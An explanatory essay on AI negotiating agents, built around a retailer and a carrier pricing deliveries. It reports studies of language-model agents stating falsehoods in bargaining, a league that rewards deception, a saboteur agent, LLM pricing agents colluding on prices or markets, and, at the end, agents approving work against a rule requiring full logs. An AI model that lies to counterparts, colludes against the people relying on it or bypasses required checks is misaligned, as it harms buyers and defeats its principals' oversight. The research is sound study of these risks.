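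A retailer can more easily notice the difference than someone selling one bike, because it buys thousands of similar deliveries. It could copy Anthropic's design by assigning deliveries at random to two agents and comparing the average prices. If it moves all its deliveries to a new agent at once, it won't know whether a change in price came from the agent or the market.

### Does a stronger model win?

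Opus did better than Haiku, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini. General capability is a less reliable guide when comparing models from different companies, as Qwen3-Max's weakness in selling shows. Training a model to negotiate can also matter. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained as a buyer captured 84% of the surplus in completed deals, while GPT-5.4, a much more capable model in general, captured 44% against the same kind of simulated seller.

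It is less clear how well that training carries over to unfamiliar deals. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained selling agents based on Google's open Gemma 4 models. On the study's main score, the trained 12-billion-parameter model got 0.588, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.515. On kinds of negotiation left out of the training, its lead shrank to 0.593 against 0.544, a gap small enough to be chance. On those same kinds, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.638 without negotiation training, and training raised that only to 0.647. Some of what the models learned seems to apply only to the kinds of negotiation they practised.

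So a "stronger" agent has to mean one that is better at the kind of deal it will negotiate. A small trained agent may be the better choice for a carrier that sells the same few services every day, while a more capable general model is probably safer for unusual contracts.

More evidence is coming from Yale, which has publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find which model does best and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the university's December announcement didn't name the models or the winner, so a buyer can't use it to choose between agents.

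### Do instructions matter?

In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively did not seem to improve results. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking price, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance. In Project Swap, Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

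Liang and Xu, on the other hand, found that the patience factor, a number in the prompt, had a large effect on how the surplus was split. A buyer with a factor of 0.9 facing a seller with 0.4 got 71% of the surplus on average, and with the factors reversed the buyer got 40%. The less patient side loses more with each further round, so it has more reason to accept a poor offer. Two perfectly rational players would have given the buyer about 91% in the first case and 13% in the second, so patience moved the models' splits in the predicted direction, but they stayed much closer to even.

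Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience. The factors in their calculation explain only about 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total. The unexplained variation comes from chance and from factors the calculation omits, including which company made the model.

A principal can write a patience factor into the prompt that differs from its real cost of waiting. For example, a carrier that needs a booking before noon could tell its agent to bargain as if it had all week. Whether a false factor helped depended on the model, its role and the true factor. When sellers had a true factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more with 0.9 in the prompt. When the true factor was 0.9, every model did best as a seller with the true factor in the prompt, but five did better as buyers when the prompt made them less patient.

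Copying the best settings into a real agent would also be risky. Liang and Xu identified them after seeing the results, which makes the gains look larger than they would be in new negotiations. They told each agent the other side's patience factor, whereas a real carrier wouldn't reveal that it was in a hurry. And the counterpart's factor stayed at 0.9, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both principals adjust their prompts.

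These findings are compatible if instructions about numbers matter more than instructions about manner. The patience factor changed what each offer was worth to the agent. A higher asking price in Project Deal changed where the agent started, although some of those sellers may have asked for more because they had better things to sell. Telling the agent to be tough changed neither the value of an offer nor the starting price. For the retailer, this means getting the value of each delivery window right before adjusting the agent's manner.

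Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that warm agents won more in the MIT competition does not necessarily contradict this. Warmth helped there by preventing impasses, and it had less room to help in Liang and Xu's self-play runs because the flagship models always agreed. The competition also can't show whether the prompt or the model matters more, because every agent used the same model. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) do provide some contrary evidence, which Anthropic acknowledges. They found that the way people wrote their prompts affected how well their agents performed.

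Companies can also restrict the agents to exchanging numbers. When Liang and Xu removed the free-text messages, the rate of agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and the captured surplus from 95.4% to 92.8%. Those losses are modest given that the restriction closes the channel that the MIT competitors used for prompt injection. But with GPT-5-mini on both sides, it also raised the buyer's share from 42% to 51%, so a carrier using that model would have a reason to object.

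### Comparisons with people, and with newer models

Language models roughly match people at creating value when they bargain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents through the same trading games. People and language models reached similar total surpluses, but the models made more conservative offers. The statistical agents did best, making aggressive proposals that others often rejected. *PieArena* (2026) used business-school cases and 167 human sessions, and found that leading models had reached the level of MBA students.

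Neither result shows that using an agent would work better than relying on an experienced buyer who knows the carriers personally, or than keeping the existing terms.

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer current. The OpenAI and Google models that Liang and Xu tested have successors, as does Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model in Project Deal. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists GPT-6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 among the releases of one week around the start of September 2026. The other tests used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are also older than those releases.

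Liang and Xu expect the exact shares and rankings to change but the broad patterns to last, including the differences between companies and the concentration of losing contracts among weaker models. The poor results of old, small models remain relevant wherever a vendor uses a cheap model to save money. A retailer should ask which model its negotiating agent runs on and repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes the model. An update could turn a good buyer into a poor one without any change to the agent's name, price or instructions.

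## Detecting and discouraging misrepresentation

The carrier's agent can't check the retailer's agent's claim that a whole-day delivery window would be very inconvenient, but the claim may still change the price. If the agents bargain honestly and settle on the whole day at $62, the retailer gains $28 and the carrier $27. Suppose the retailer's agent instead claims that the wider window costs it $24, not $10, and holds out for a price of $56. The retailer then gains $34, and the carrier still gains $1 more than it would from a two-hour window at $80. But if the retailer's agent claims a cost of $30, more than the $25 the carrier would save, the wider window no longer seems worthwhile, and the two sides together lose the $15 it would have gained them.

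### Hidden, phantom and decoy deliveries

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin analysed when agents benefit from lying in negotiations in *Rules of Encounter* (1994), a book on designing negotiation procedures for computers. IFAAMAS, the foundation behind a leading conference on multi-agent systems, gave it an Influential Paper Award in 2026. In their delivery problem, two agents have parcels to deliver from the same depot. Both know the map and the length of every trip, and they can swap parcels before setting out. Each agent's list of parcels is private, so either can lie about it.

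Suppose carriers A and B each have one parcel for Hill, a $60 round trip, and one for Mill, a $20 round trip in the opposite direction. Each would spend $80 working alone. If one carrier delivers both Hill parcels and the other delivers both Mill parcels, the first saves $20 and the second saves $60. The agents' shared rule is to choose the division with the largest product of the two savings, and to toss a coin if two divisions tie. Here, the two ways of assigning the destinations tie because both products are 1,200, so an honest carrier saves $40 on average.

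A can do better by lying:

| What A declares | Division under the rule | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| Both parcels (the truth) | Coin toss for Hill and Mill | Saves $40 on average |
| Only the Hill parcel | A drives to Mill, B to Hill | Saves $60 |
| An extra parcel for Lake, $50 beyond Mill | A drives to Mill and Lake, B to Hill | Saves $60 |
| An extra parcel for Lake, $10 beyond Mill | A drives to Hill, B to Mill and Lake | B catches the lie |

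In the second row, A hides a task by not declaring its Mill parcel. A then seems to have only $60 of work, so the rule gives it the cheap trip, and A takes the parcel along.

The extra parcel for Lake is a phantom task, a delivery that doesn't exist. If Lake adds $50 to the Mill trip, sending A to Mill and Lake gives declared savings of $60 and $20, with a product of 1,200. Sending B instead gives $70 and $10, with a product of 700. A therefore gets the trip, drives to Mill and skips Lake. If Lake adds only $10, sending B to Mill and Lake gives the best product, 30 × 50 = 1,500. B's driver then asks for the Lake parcel, which A can't provide.

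A decoy is a fake delivery with a real parcel, such as an empty box addressed to Lake. B can't catch this lie, because A can produce the box. But with the $10 detour, A would still have to drive to Hill and would save only $20, half of what it saves on average by being honest. With the $50 detour, the decoy saves A the same $60 as the phantom, without the risk of being caught.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin classify such problems by how the costs of tasks combine. An agent gains nothing from phantoms or decoys if each delivery costs the same whatever else is in the van, for instance because every village has its own road. If Lake had its own road, A could not raise its average above the honest $40, whatever cost it claimed for Lake. Hiding the Mill parcel would still work, since Hill and Mill are already on separate roads.

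They also studied a draw in which one carrier makes all the deliveries, with the odds set so that both expect the same saving. If A and B are honest, each has a 50% chance of doing the whole $80 round and saves $40 on average. If A hides its Mill parcel, its chance of doing the round falls to 37.5%, but it has to make its own trip to Mill whenever B does the round, so its average saving drops to $37.50. The $50 phantom raises A's chance of doing the round to 69%, which cuts its average saving to about $25. The other 31% of the time, B does the round and discovers the lie.

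The draw removes the gain from phantoms and decoys wherever an extra stop adds no more driving to a long round than to a shorter one contained in it. This condition holds when roads branch out from the depot and never rejoin. On a network with loops, a carrier can still gain from a decoy, but a phantom still risks exposure whenever B might do the round. The draw also removes the gain from hiding for a carrier whose declared load requires no more driving than the other's, as long as combining two loads never requires more driving than delivering them separately.

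Few companies would let a random draw decide who does a whole day's deliveries, and one van might not hold all the parcels. The draw discourages lying because a company that submits a false delivery list changes its own workload. Lying about a reservation value has no such effect, and the other side cannot ask to see a parcel as proof.

### A league that rewards deception

Researchers have also built agents that mislead on purpose. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) describes a contest in which agents bargained over several terms by alternating offers and earned points for deceiving each other. They exchanged only offers, not text, so they had to mislead through the deals they proposed.

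The rules illustrate this with a fruit basket. Anna likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas, while Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If both are honest, Anna might take the cherries and Bart the bananas, and they might split the apples. But if Anna knows that Bart wants the bananas, she can pretend they are her favourite too, then give them up as a concession in return for all the apples and cherries. Without knowing Bart's preferences, she might pretend to want the wrong fruit.

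Agent A's score for a negotiation is

adv(A) + τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B))

The first part, adv(A), is A's gain over its reservation value, divided by the largest gain any deal could have given it. The second part is A's share of one extra point. τ(A) measures how accurately A has modelled B's preferences, and τ(B) measures how accurately B has modelled A's. Ignoring ties, each is the fraction of pairs of deals that the model ranks in the right order, so guessing scores about 0.5.

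If A's model of B scores 0.8 and B's model of A scores 0.4, A gets 0.8/1.2, or two thirds, of the extra point. B's score is below 0.5, the score for guessing, so A has misled B. But A could have gained most of its advantage just by concealing its preferences. A would have got half the point if B's model had also scored 0.8, and 62% if B had been left to guess. Misleading B adds only another five percentage points.

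The bonus is also far larger than deception would be worth to most companies. In the delivery contract, the retailer's best outcome is a two-hour window at $55, a gain of $45. Raising the bonus from half a point to two thirds adds as much to the score as $7.50 of profit. An agent tuned to this score might accept a worse price to keep its secret, and it would get the bonus even if the negotiation failed.

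ANAC announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026. On the season's leaderboard, which is separate from the final standings, ChangAgent led with 5,154 points after a tournament of 25,600 negotiations. AgentNexus_2.0 had 5,092, and the organisers' default agent came last with 1,245. These totals combine both parts of the score, so a high rank could reflect good deception or good bargaining. The rules also banned agents from storing anything between negotiations, so agents could not remember which counterparts had deceived them.

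### Withholding a limit and stating a falsehood

An agent may keep its principal's limit private when it bargains. The retailer's agent can open at $55, refuse to say how high it would go, and reject $80 without giving a reason, without saying anything false. If it says another carrier has quoted $65 when none has, it is lying about a fact, and the carrier may cut its price as a result. If the agent is authorised to pay up to $85, "I can't go above $80" is also false, although many human negotiators would consider it an ordinary bluff.

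*PieArena* measures false statements of fact, so an agent that doesn't disclose its limit isn't counted as lying. Thirteen language models played three cases adapted from business-school courses, exchanging free text for up to six rounds. In one case, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate a job offer covering pay, start date, location and other terms. In another, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm for an upfront payment, plus a bonus if regulators approve the invention. In the third, a homeowner and a contractor haggle only over the price of a job.

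GPT-5 judged each transcript without being told which models took part. It compared the agents' statements with the facts in their private instructions and counted the false claims that mattered to the negotiation. The lie rate is the number of these claims per message, so a rate of 40% means two false claims in every five messages.

| Model | All three cases | Price only | Several terms |
|---|---|---|---|
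| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 24% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 35% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 29% | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 11% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 6% | 12% | 3% |

Large differences in this table are more reliable than small ones. Two people also counted lies in 96 of the transcripts. GPT-5's counts had a correlation of 0.755 with their average, while the two people's counts had a correlation of only 0.64 with each other. The researchers picked GPT-5 from eight candidate judges because its counts came closest to the people's, but the eight judges' counts agreed poorly with one another.

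Many models lied more when price was the only term open to negotiation. The paper suggests that an agent with nothing else to trade relies on claims about costs, urgency and rival quotes, which the other side can't check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results fit that explanation, but Gemini 3 Pro lied twice as often when several terms were negotiable.

Agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to get slightly better deals. Among 3,270 completed deals in the two cases with several terms, an agent that made one more false claim per message than its counterpart got an average of 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. For a more typical gap in false claims, the difference was 1.9 points, or about $1 of the $55 surplus on a whole-day delivery. The analysis adjusts for which models were negotiating, but it can't establish that the lies caused the gain. It also leaves out failed negotiations,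 so it would miss any deals that lying ruined.

A company can therefore choose a more honest model without giving up much. Grok 4 made one false claim in nine messages and still got just over half of the surplus on average. But the company should test the complete agent, because added instructions can change how often it lies. When the researchers gave each model extra steps for tracking the negotiation and planning its next move, Claude Opus 4.5's lie rate fell from 27% to 19%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 33% to 46%.

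A good impression is poor evidence that an agent is honest. A second judge rated GPT-5.2 the most suitable agent for repeat business, despite its lie rate of 34%. The judge was also GPT-5.2, which is another reason to treat the rating with caution.

The retailer can tell its agent to keep limits private and to state only facts that the retailer has supplied. The retailer can then compare a sample of transcripts with its own records, as GPT-5 did with the private instructions. The carrier can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the retailer's records, so it needs either evidence for each claim or a procedure in which making false claims brings no advantage.

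### Auctions that make honesty the best policy

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which three bidders value an item at $40, $65 and $90. If all three bid honestly, the third wins, pays $65 and gains $25.

In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid, whatever the others do, because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays. Suppose the two highest bidders value an item at $90 and $65. The $90 bidder can't lower its price by bidding $80, since it would still pay $65. If it bids $60, it loses an item it could have had for $25 less than its value. If the $65 bidder raises its bid to $95, it wins but pays $90, which is $25 more than the item is worth to it. Economists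 call such a procedure strategy-proof, meaning that no party can gain by misstating its private information.

A retailer choosing among carriers can run the auction in reverse, so that the lowest bidder wins and the retailer pays it the second-lowest bid. If the carriers' costs are $60, $66, $75 and $80 and each bids its cost, the $60 carrier wins, receives $66 and earns $6. If it were paid its own bid, it would earn nothing by bidding honestly, which is the problem Sandholm's dispatch centres would have faced. If the $60 carrier bids $70 instead, it loses the job. If the $66 carrier bids $55, it wins but receives $60 and loses $6 on the delivery.

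The carriers have to trust the retailer to run the auction honestly, because a fictitious bid of $61 would save the retailer $5. The retailer can reassure them by having carriers sign their bids and showing the winner the signed bid that set the price. The method also needs at least two competing carriers. With one buyer and one seller, no procedure can generally make honesty the best policy for both and complete every worthwhile trade without outside money.

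A strategy-proof procedure removes the reason to lie, but the agent still has to submit the right number. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two small open models from Meta in 30 auctions each, with the three values above. With both models, the item correctly went to the bidder who valued it at $90 every time. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly $90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from $75 to $100.

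Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a guarantee about a procedure doesn't automatically carry over to the model that uses it. They are right, but this doesn't mean Llama 3.1 was trying to deceive anyone. Bidding $75 instead of $90 can't lower the price in this auction, so the inaccurate bids look like mistakes. They did no harm only because the next bidder's value was far lower. Against a rival bidding $80, the model would have lost an item worth $90 to it that a truthful bid would have won for $80. The figures also cover only winning bids, although the second-highest bid sets the price.

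To avoid such mistakes, the carrier can use an ordinary program instead of a language model to submit the $60 delivery cost that its software has calculated.

### What structured messages and checking change

A language model can also break the rules of a negotiation by mistake, for example by accepting its own offer. In a separate bargaining experiment, Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether a fixed message format and an automatic checker would help. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B between them. The first agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the second had the opposite values. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, they get a combined 400 points, the maximum. If they split both goods evenly, they get 300, or 75% of the maximum.

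The agents bargained in free text, with structured messages, or with structured messages and a checker. A structured message had to be an offer, an acceptance or an exit, with fields such as the turn number and the proposed division. The checker sat between the agents and returned any message that broke a rule, such as an attempt to move the deadline. The table gives the average share of the 400 points in completed deals, with the standard deviation in brackets:

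| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 75% (10 points) | 76% (9 points) |
| Structured messages | 76% (15 points) | 84% (7 points) |
| Structured messages and checking | 78% (8 points) | 83% (6 points) |

Structured messages helped Scout find better trades but made little difference to Llama 3.1, which stayed close to an even split. Checking hardly changed the averages, but it made Llama 3.1's results more consistent and Scout's slightly more consistent.

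In free text, 90% of Llama 3.1's negotiations and 93% of Scout's ended in a deal, while all of them did with structured messages. But when Albayaydh and Zhao read Llama 3.1's three free-text failures, they found two were real agreements that their software had missed because the agent hadn't written "ACCEPT" in the expected way. For companies, the main benefit of structured messages may be that both sides can tell whether they have a deal.

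None of this has been shown to make the agents more honest. The bargaining experiment didn't measure false claims. Every auction used both the format and the checker, so the results don't show whether either made bids more truthful. The checker can require a coded commitment that stops a bidder from changing its bid after seeing the others, but it can't verify that the original bid matched the bidder's true value. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that it also wouldn't detect manipulation in a message that follows the format.

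The retailer's claim that another carrier has quoted $65 would therefore pass such a check. A stricter format could require the agent to attach the rival's signed quote, and the checker could verify the signature as it would a credential in trust negotiation. The quote would have to name the route and the date, or the retailer could reuse a quote it got for a much easier job. Where such proof doesn't exist, the carrier's agent should ignore the claim when pricing the job.

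### Using a counterpart's record

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also learn whom to believe. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents do this. Five agents negotiated a project with five terms, and a proposal passed if four agents supported it. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail, but its objections had to sound reasonable. The same five agents played 20 games in a row, each with at least one possible deal that suited all four honest agents.

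After each game, the honest agents gave every other agent a trust score from 0 to 1. These scores were the only information they carried into the next game. Sarker and colleagues compared three scoring methods, in which the agent chose its own criteria, followed a fixed rubric, or reported good and bad behaviour to a program that calculated the score. The third method, a beta reputation system, starts every agent at 0.5 and gives less weight to older evidence. Without that discount, an agent with eight good observations and two bad ones would score (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75.

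The honest agents soon identified the saboteur. In the groups with two tough bargainers, they gave it the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game, depending on the model and the method. But having the scores didn't reliably help them reach more deals. They did better when their instructions also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes, and then mainly on one of the two models. The table gives the share of games that ended in a deal, with ranges across the three scoring methods:

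| Model and honest group | No scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one tough bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two tough bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one tough bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two tough bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |

To separate the effect of the scores from that of the guidance, Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided Grok agents had formed. In the groups with one tough bargainer, this alone raised the share of games with a deal by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers or with 0.5 throughout, the guidance no longer produced a reliable gain. Agents therefore need both accurate scores and instructions for using them.

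The agents' private reasoning helps explain the failures. Some honest agents expected the saboteur to reject a proposal, concluded that it would fail anyway, and voted against it. Four votes were enough to pass a proposal, so their own rejection blocked the deal. Others trusted the proposer but held out for a better deal.

Unlike the saboteur in the experiment, who wanted no deal, a lying carrier usually wants one at a better price. Four agents can also outvote a fifth, but a retailer dealing with one carrier can only ask for proof, change the terms or go elsewhere. Despite these differences, a retailer shouldn't put a carrier's trust score of 0.4 in its agent's prompt and expect the agent to work out what to do with it.

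If a carrier's vans arrive an hour later than promised on average, the retailer's program can add an hour to that carrier's stated arrival times before comparing bids. The retailer learns within hours whether a carrier arrived on time, but may never learn whether the delivery cost the carrier $75. It should therefore score carriers on promises it can check and ignore what they say about their costs.

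## Detecting and preventing collusion

Carriers in a second-price auction can gain by lying only if they do it together. In the earlier example with four carriers, the retailer pays the cheapest one $66 if they all bid honestly. If the other three agree to bid $95, the same carrier wins but the retailer pays $95. The losing carriers give up nothing by going along, since they would have lost anyway, and the four can share the extra $29.

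This is collusion. Parties who are supposed to compete with each other, or to check each other's work, cooperate at the expense of someone who relies on them not to. AI agents could do this in three ways:

- The agents of rival sellers keep prices high. If they do so without any agreement, simply by not undercutting one another, economists call it tacit collusion.
- Rival sellers coordinate through a shared vendor or platform, which collects data from all of them and recommends a price to each.
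- A buyer's agent and a seller's agent settle on something that harms one of their own principals.

In an ordinary bargain, such as the retailer and the carrier agreeing on a whole-day window at $62, the buyer and seller both gain and no one else loses. But carriers that agree among themselves to charge $95 create no surplus and only take money from the retailer. If a delivery is worth $90 to the retailer, their agreement even destroys surplus, because the delivery no longer takes place.

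However, agents can also use a bargaining channel to collude. Carriers have good reasons to let their agents talk, such as handing each other awkward deliveries, as Sandholm's dispatch centres did. But an agent that can offer to take a rival's village stop for $27.50 can also mention that it is quoting the retailer $90 this week. The retailer can also create such a channel by accident. If its agent tells each carrier what the others have quoted to get a better offer, all the carriers learn their rivals' prices.

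### Measuring collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, measured collusion between pricing algorithms by comparing profits:

collusion measure = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what each firm earns when both set the price that maximises their own profit today, given the other's price. Monopoly profit is what each would earn if a single owner set both prices. The measure is 0 under competition, 1 under perfect collusion, and negative if the firms earn less than the competitive profit.

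In their main experiment, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to supply. Treating that as $1 and assuming 1,000 potential customers, their demand formula gives these figures:

| Outcome | Price | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.473 | 471 | $222.9 |
| Most common shared price | $1.780 | 414 | $323.0 |
| Monopoly | $1.925 | 365 | $337.5 |

The middle row shows the most common price when both algorithms settled on the same one. At that price, the measure is (323.0 − 222.9) / (337.5 − 222.9), or about 0.87. The average over 1,000 sessions was 0.85.

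Some later studies use prices in the formula instead of profits, which gives lower numbers. A price of $1.78 is only about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In the same market, the algorithms in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) set an average price 38% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. If both firms charged that average price, their profits would be 57% of the way.

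A retailer can't calculate either version of the measure for its carriers, because it doesn't know their costs. The measure is mainly useful in experiments, where researchers know the competitive price.

### How the algorithms punished price cuts

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Each algorithm kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given the prices both firms had charged last time. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried one at random, and updated the table with the result. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

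High profits alone don't prove collusion, since the algorithms might not have learned that a price cut would raise their profits. To check, the researchers waited until the strategies had settled and then forced one algorithm to undercut the other for one period. If both had been charging $1.78, the other algorithm then cut its price by 13%, to about $1.54. Both gradually returned to the old price, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the undercutting algorithm's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

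The threat of this short price war keeps prices high. When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory, the algorithms couldn't punish anyone, and the profit gain almost disappeared. The gain also shrank as the number of firms grew, to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

Such algorithms learn too slowly to be an obvious danger to a retailer. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,000 years if prices are set daily.

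### Sellers that run on language models

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent could see both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents couldn't exchange messages.

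The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first added that it should not undermine profitability, and the second added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

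The agents' notes help explain why. When Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set a substantially higher price. The aim of avoiding a price war was therefore part of the cause, as it would be for many human managers. The researchers found similar behaviour in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, and in a 2026 repeat of the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2.

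Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in a similar market, using the profit-based measure. These are six of them:

| Model | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

The three-firm results come from only six runs per model and vary a lot, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The models with negative scores priced so badly that their owners would have earned more by competing normally. A carrier would soon replace such models, so their scores should not reassure a buyer.

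Sellers can also collude by dividing up customers. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model firms chose how much of two goods to produce, and each good's price fell as total output rose. *Institutional AI* (2026), which builds on that experiment, reports that two firms played 50 rounds without communicating. One could make the first good for $40 and the second for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. In all ten runs with these costs, each firm ended up as almost the only producer of the good it made more cheaply. Under ordinary competition, the costlier producer would still supply about 36% of each good, so cost alone doesn't explain the split. For the retailer, the equivalent would be two carriers that serve different regions and never bid seriously in each other's.

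When agents can send messages, they may not need to learn anything from prices. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three selling agents could message each other and had no instructions to cooperate. In one simulation, an agent tried a higher price, the others followed, and the price rose step by step. In another, the agents agreed at the outset to fix prices. Fish and colleagues point to a similar result from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses.

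There is little evidence on the newest models. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tried GPT-6-Luna in two markets, one of them a double auction in which buyers and sellers both post offers and the sellers had a chat channel. Cahyono dropped both markets because even new agents with no shared history didn't start out competing, leaving no competitive baseline for comparison.

### How far the experiments apply to real markets

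A common objection is that these markets have very few sellers, all running the same software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied both, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
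| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |

With five sellers, collusion had almost disappeared. But many buyers don't have five serious bidders for each job. A retailer with four carriers may have only two that can handle chilled food on a given route. The three-seller result also shows that adding one competitor doesn't always help.

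Another objection is that simulated customers follow a fixed formula, while real demand and costs change. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they added random changes in demand or made one product better than the other. Some evidence also comes from real markets, although not from language models. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, who found that pricing algorithms raised margins only when all the local competitors had adopted them.

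The simulated customers are also passive. They see a price and buy or don't, whereas a retailer can negotiate, invite new bidders and keep each bid secret. This seriously limits how far the experiments apply to deals between companies, where the buyer has more power than the simulated customers do. A buyer that simply accepts the lowest quote every morning gives up much of this advantage.

Results also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. On a price-based measure of collusion, the agents scored 0.57 with the profitability prompt and −0.17 with the undercutting prompt, over seven runs each. A harmless-looking change to a prompt can therefore remove the problem, but sellers write the prompts and earn more from the one that leads to high prices.

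Prices can differ from the competitive level without collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that double auctions among language-model traders settle at the competitive price less reliably than auctions among people, and treats collusion as only one possible reason. A retailer that overpays loses the same amount whether or not there was collusion, although the distinction matters in court.

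### Shared vendors and copies of one agent

If several carriers buy their pricing agent from the same vendor, they may coordinate without their agents exchanging messages. The vendor may train on all their data, or recommend prices that suit its customers as a group. Harrington (2024) proposes a test for whether firms jointly decided to adopt such a product. If they did, the adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters, whereas if each firm decided independently, the average price should not depend on that number. The test needs price data from several markets with different numbers of adopters, which a regulator can obtain more easily than a single retailer can.

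ANAC's supply-chain league, where agents run simulated factories, shows how copies of one program can collude. Until 2023 it had a collusion track, in which each entrant's agent ran several factories and the rules encouraged the copies to corner the market, according to SCML, the league's documentation. The 2020 scoring used the median result, so an entrant could let one of its three factories lose money to raise the profits of the other two. The organisers closed this loophole in 2021 by pooling the accounts of each entrant's factories.

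The 2021 winner, M4, scored 383 in the collusion track and 167 in the standard track, where it had only one factory (SCML (2021)). The runner-up, CharliesAgent, scored 87 and 3. These gaps suggest that agents gained from running factories together, but the two tracks calculated scores differently, so the gaps don't measure the gain exactly. In 2022, the league changed the score to the gain itself, meaning what an agent earned from running three factories together beyond what it earned from running them separately (SCML (2022)). Only two finalists entered the track that year, and the published results list no winner. In 2023, under the same rule, M5 was the only agent listed, with a score of 29 (SCML (2023)). The league dropped the track in 2024.

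Each entrant's copies had one owner and, from 2021, shared one profit figure. Four rival carriers that use the same vendor's agent keep separate profits, so each still has a reason to undercut the others. The track is therefore better evidence of what a vendor could arrange if it controlled every copy than of what the copies would do on their own.

### When a buyer's and a seller's agents side with each other

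Suppose the retailer requires a complete temperature log before its agent accepts a chilled delivery. If the log is too long to send and both agents do better when deliveries go through, they may start using summaries instead.

Cahyono tested a similar situation, but with two agents checking each other's code as colleagues rather than a buyer and a seller. Their instructions allowed them to approve work only after receiving its complete log. Each log was at least 2,000 characters long and each message could hold only 200, so the only permitted answer was to reject. But the agents earned points for correctly judging whether the work was sound, and it usually was. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents approved anyway.

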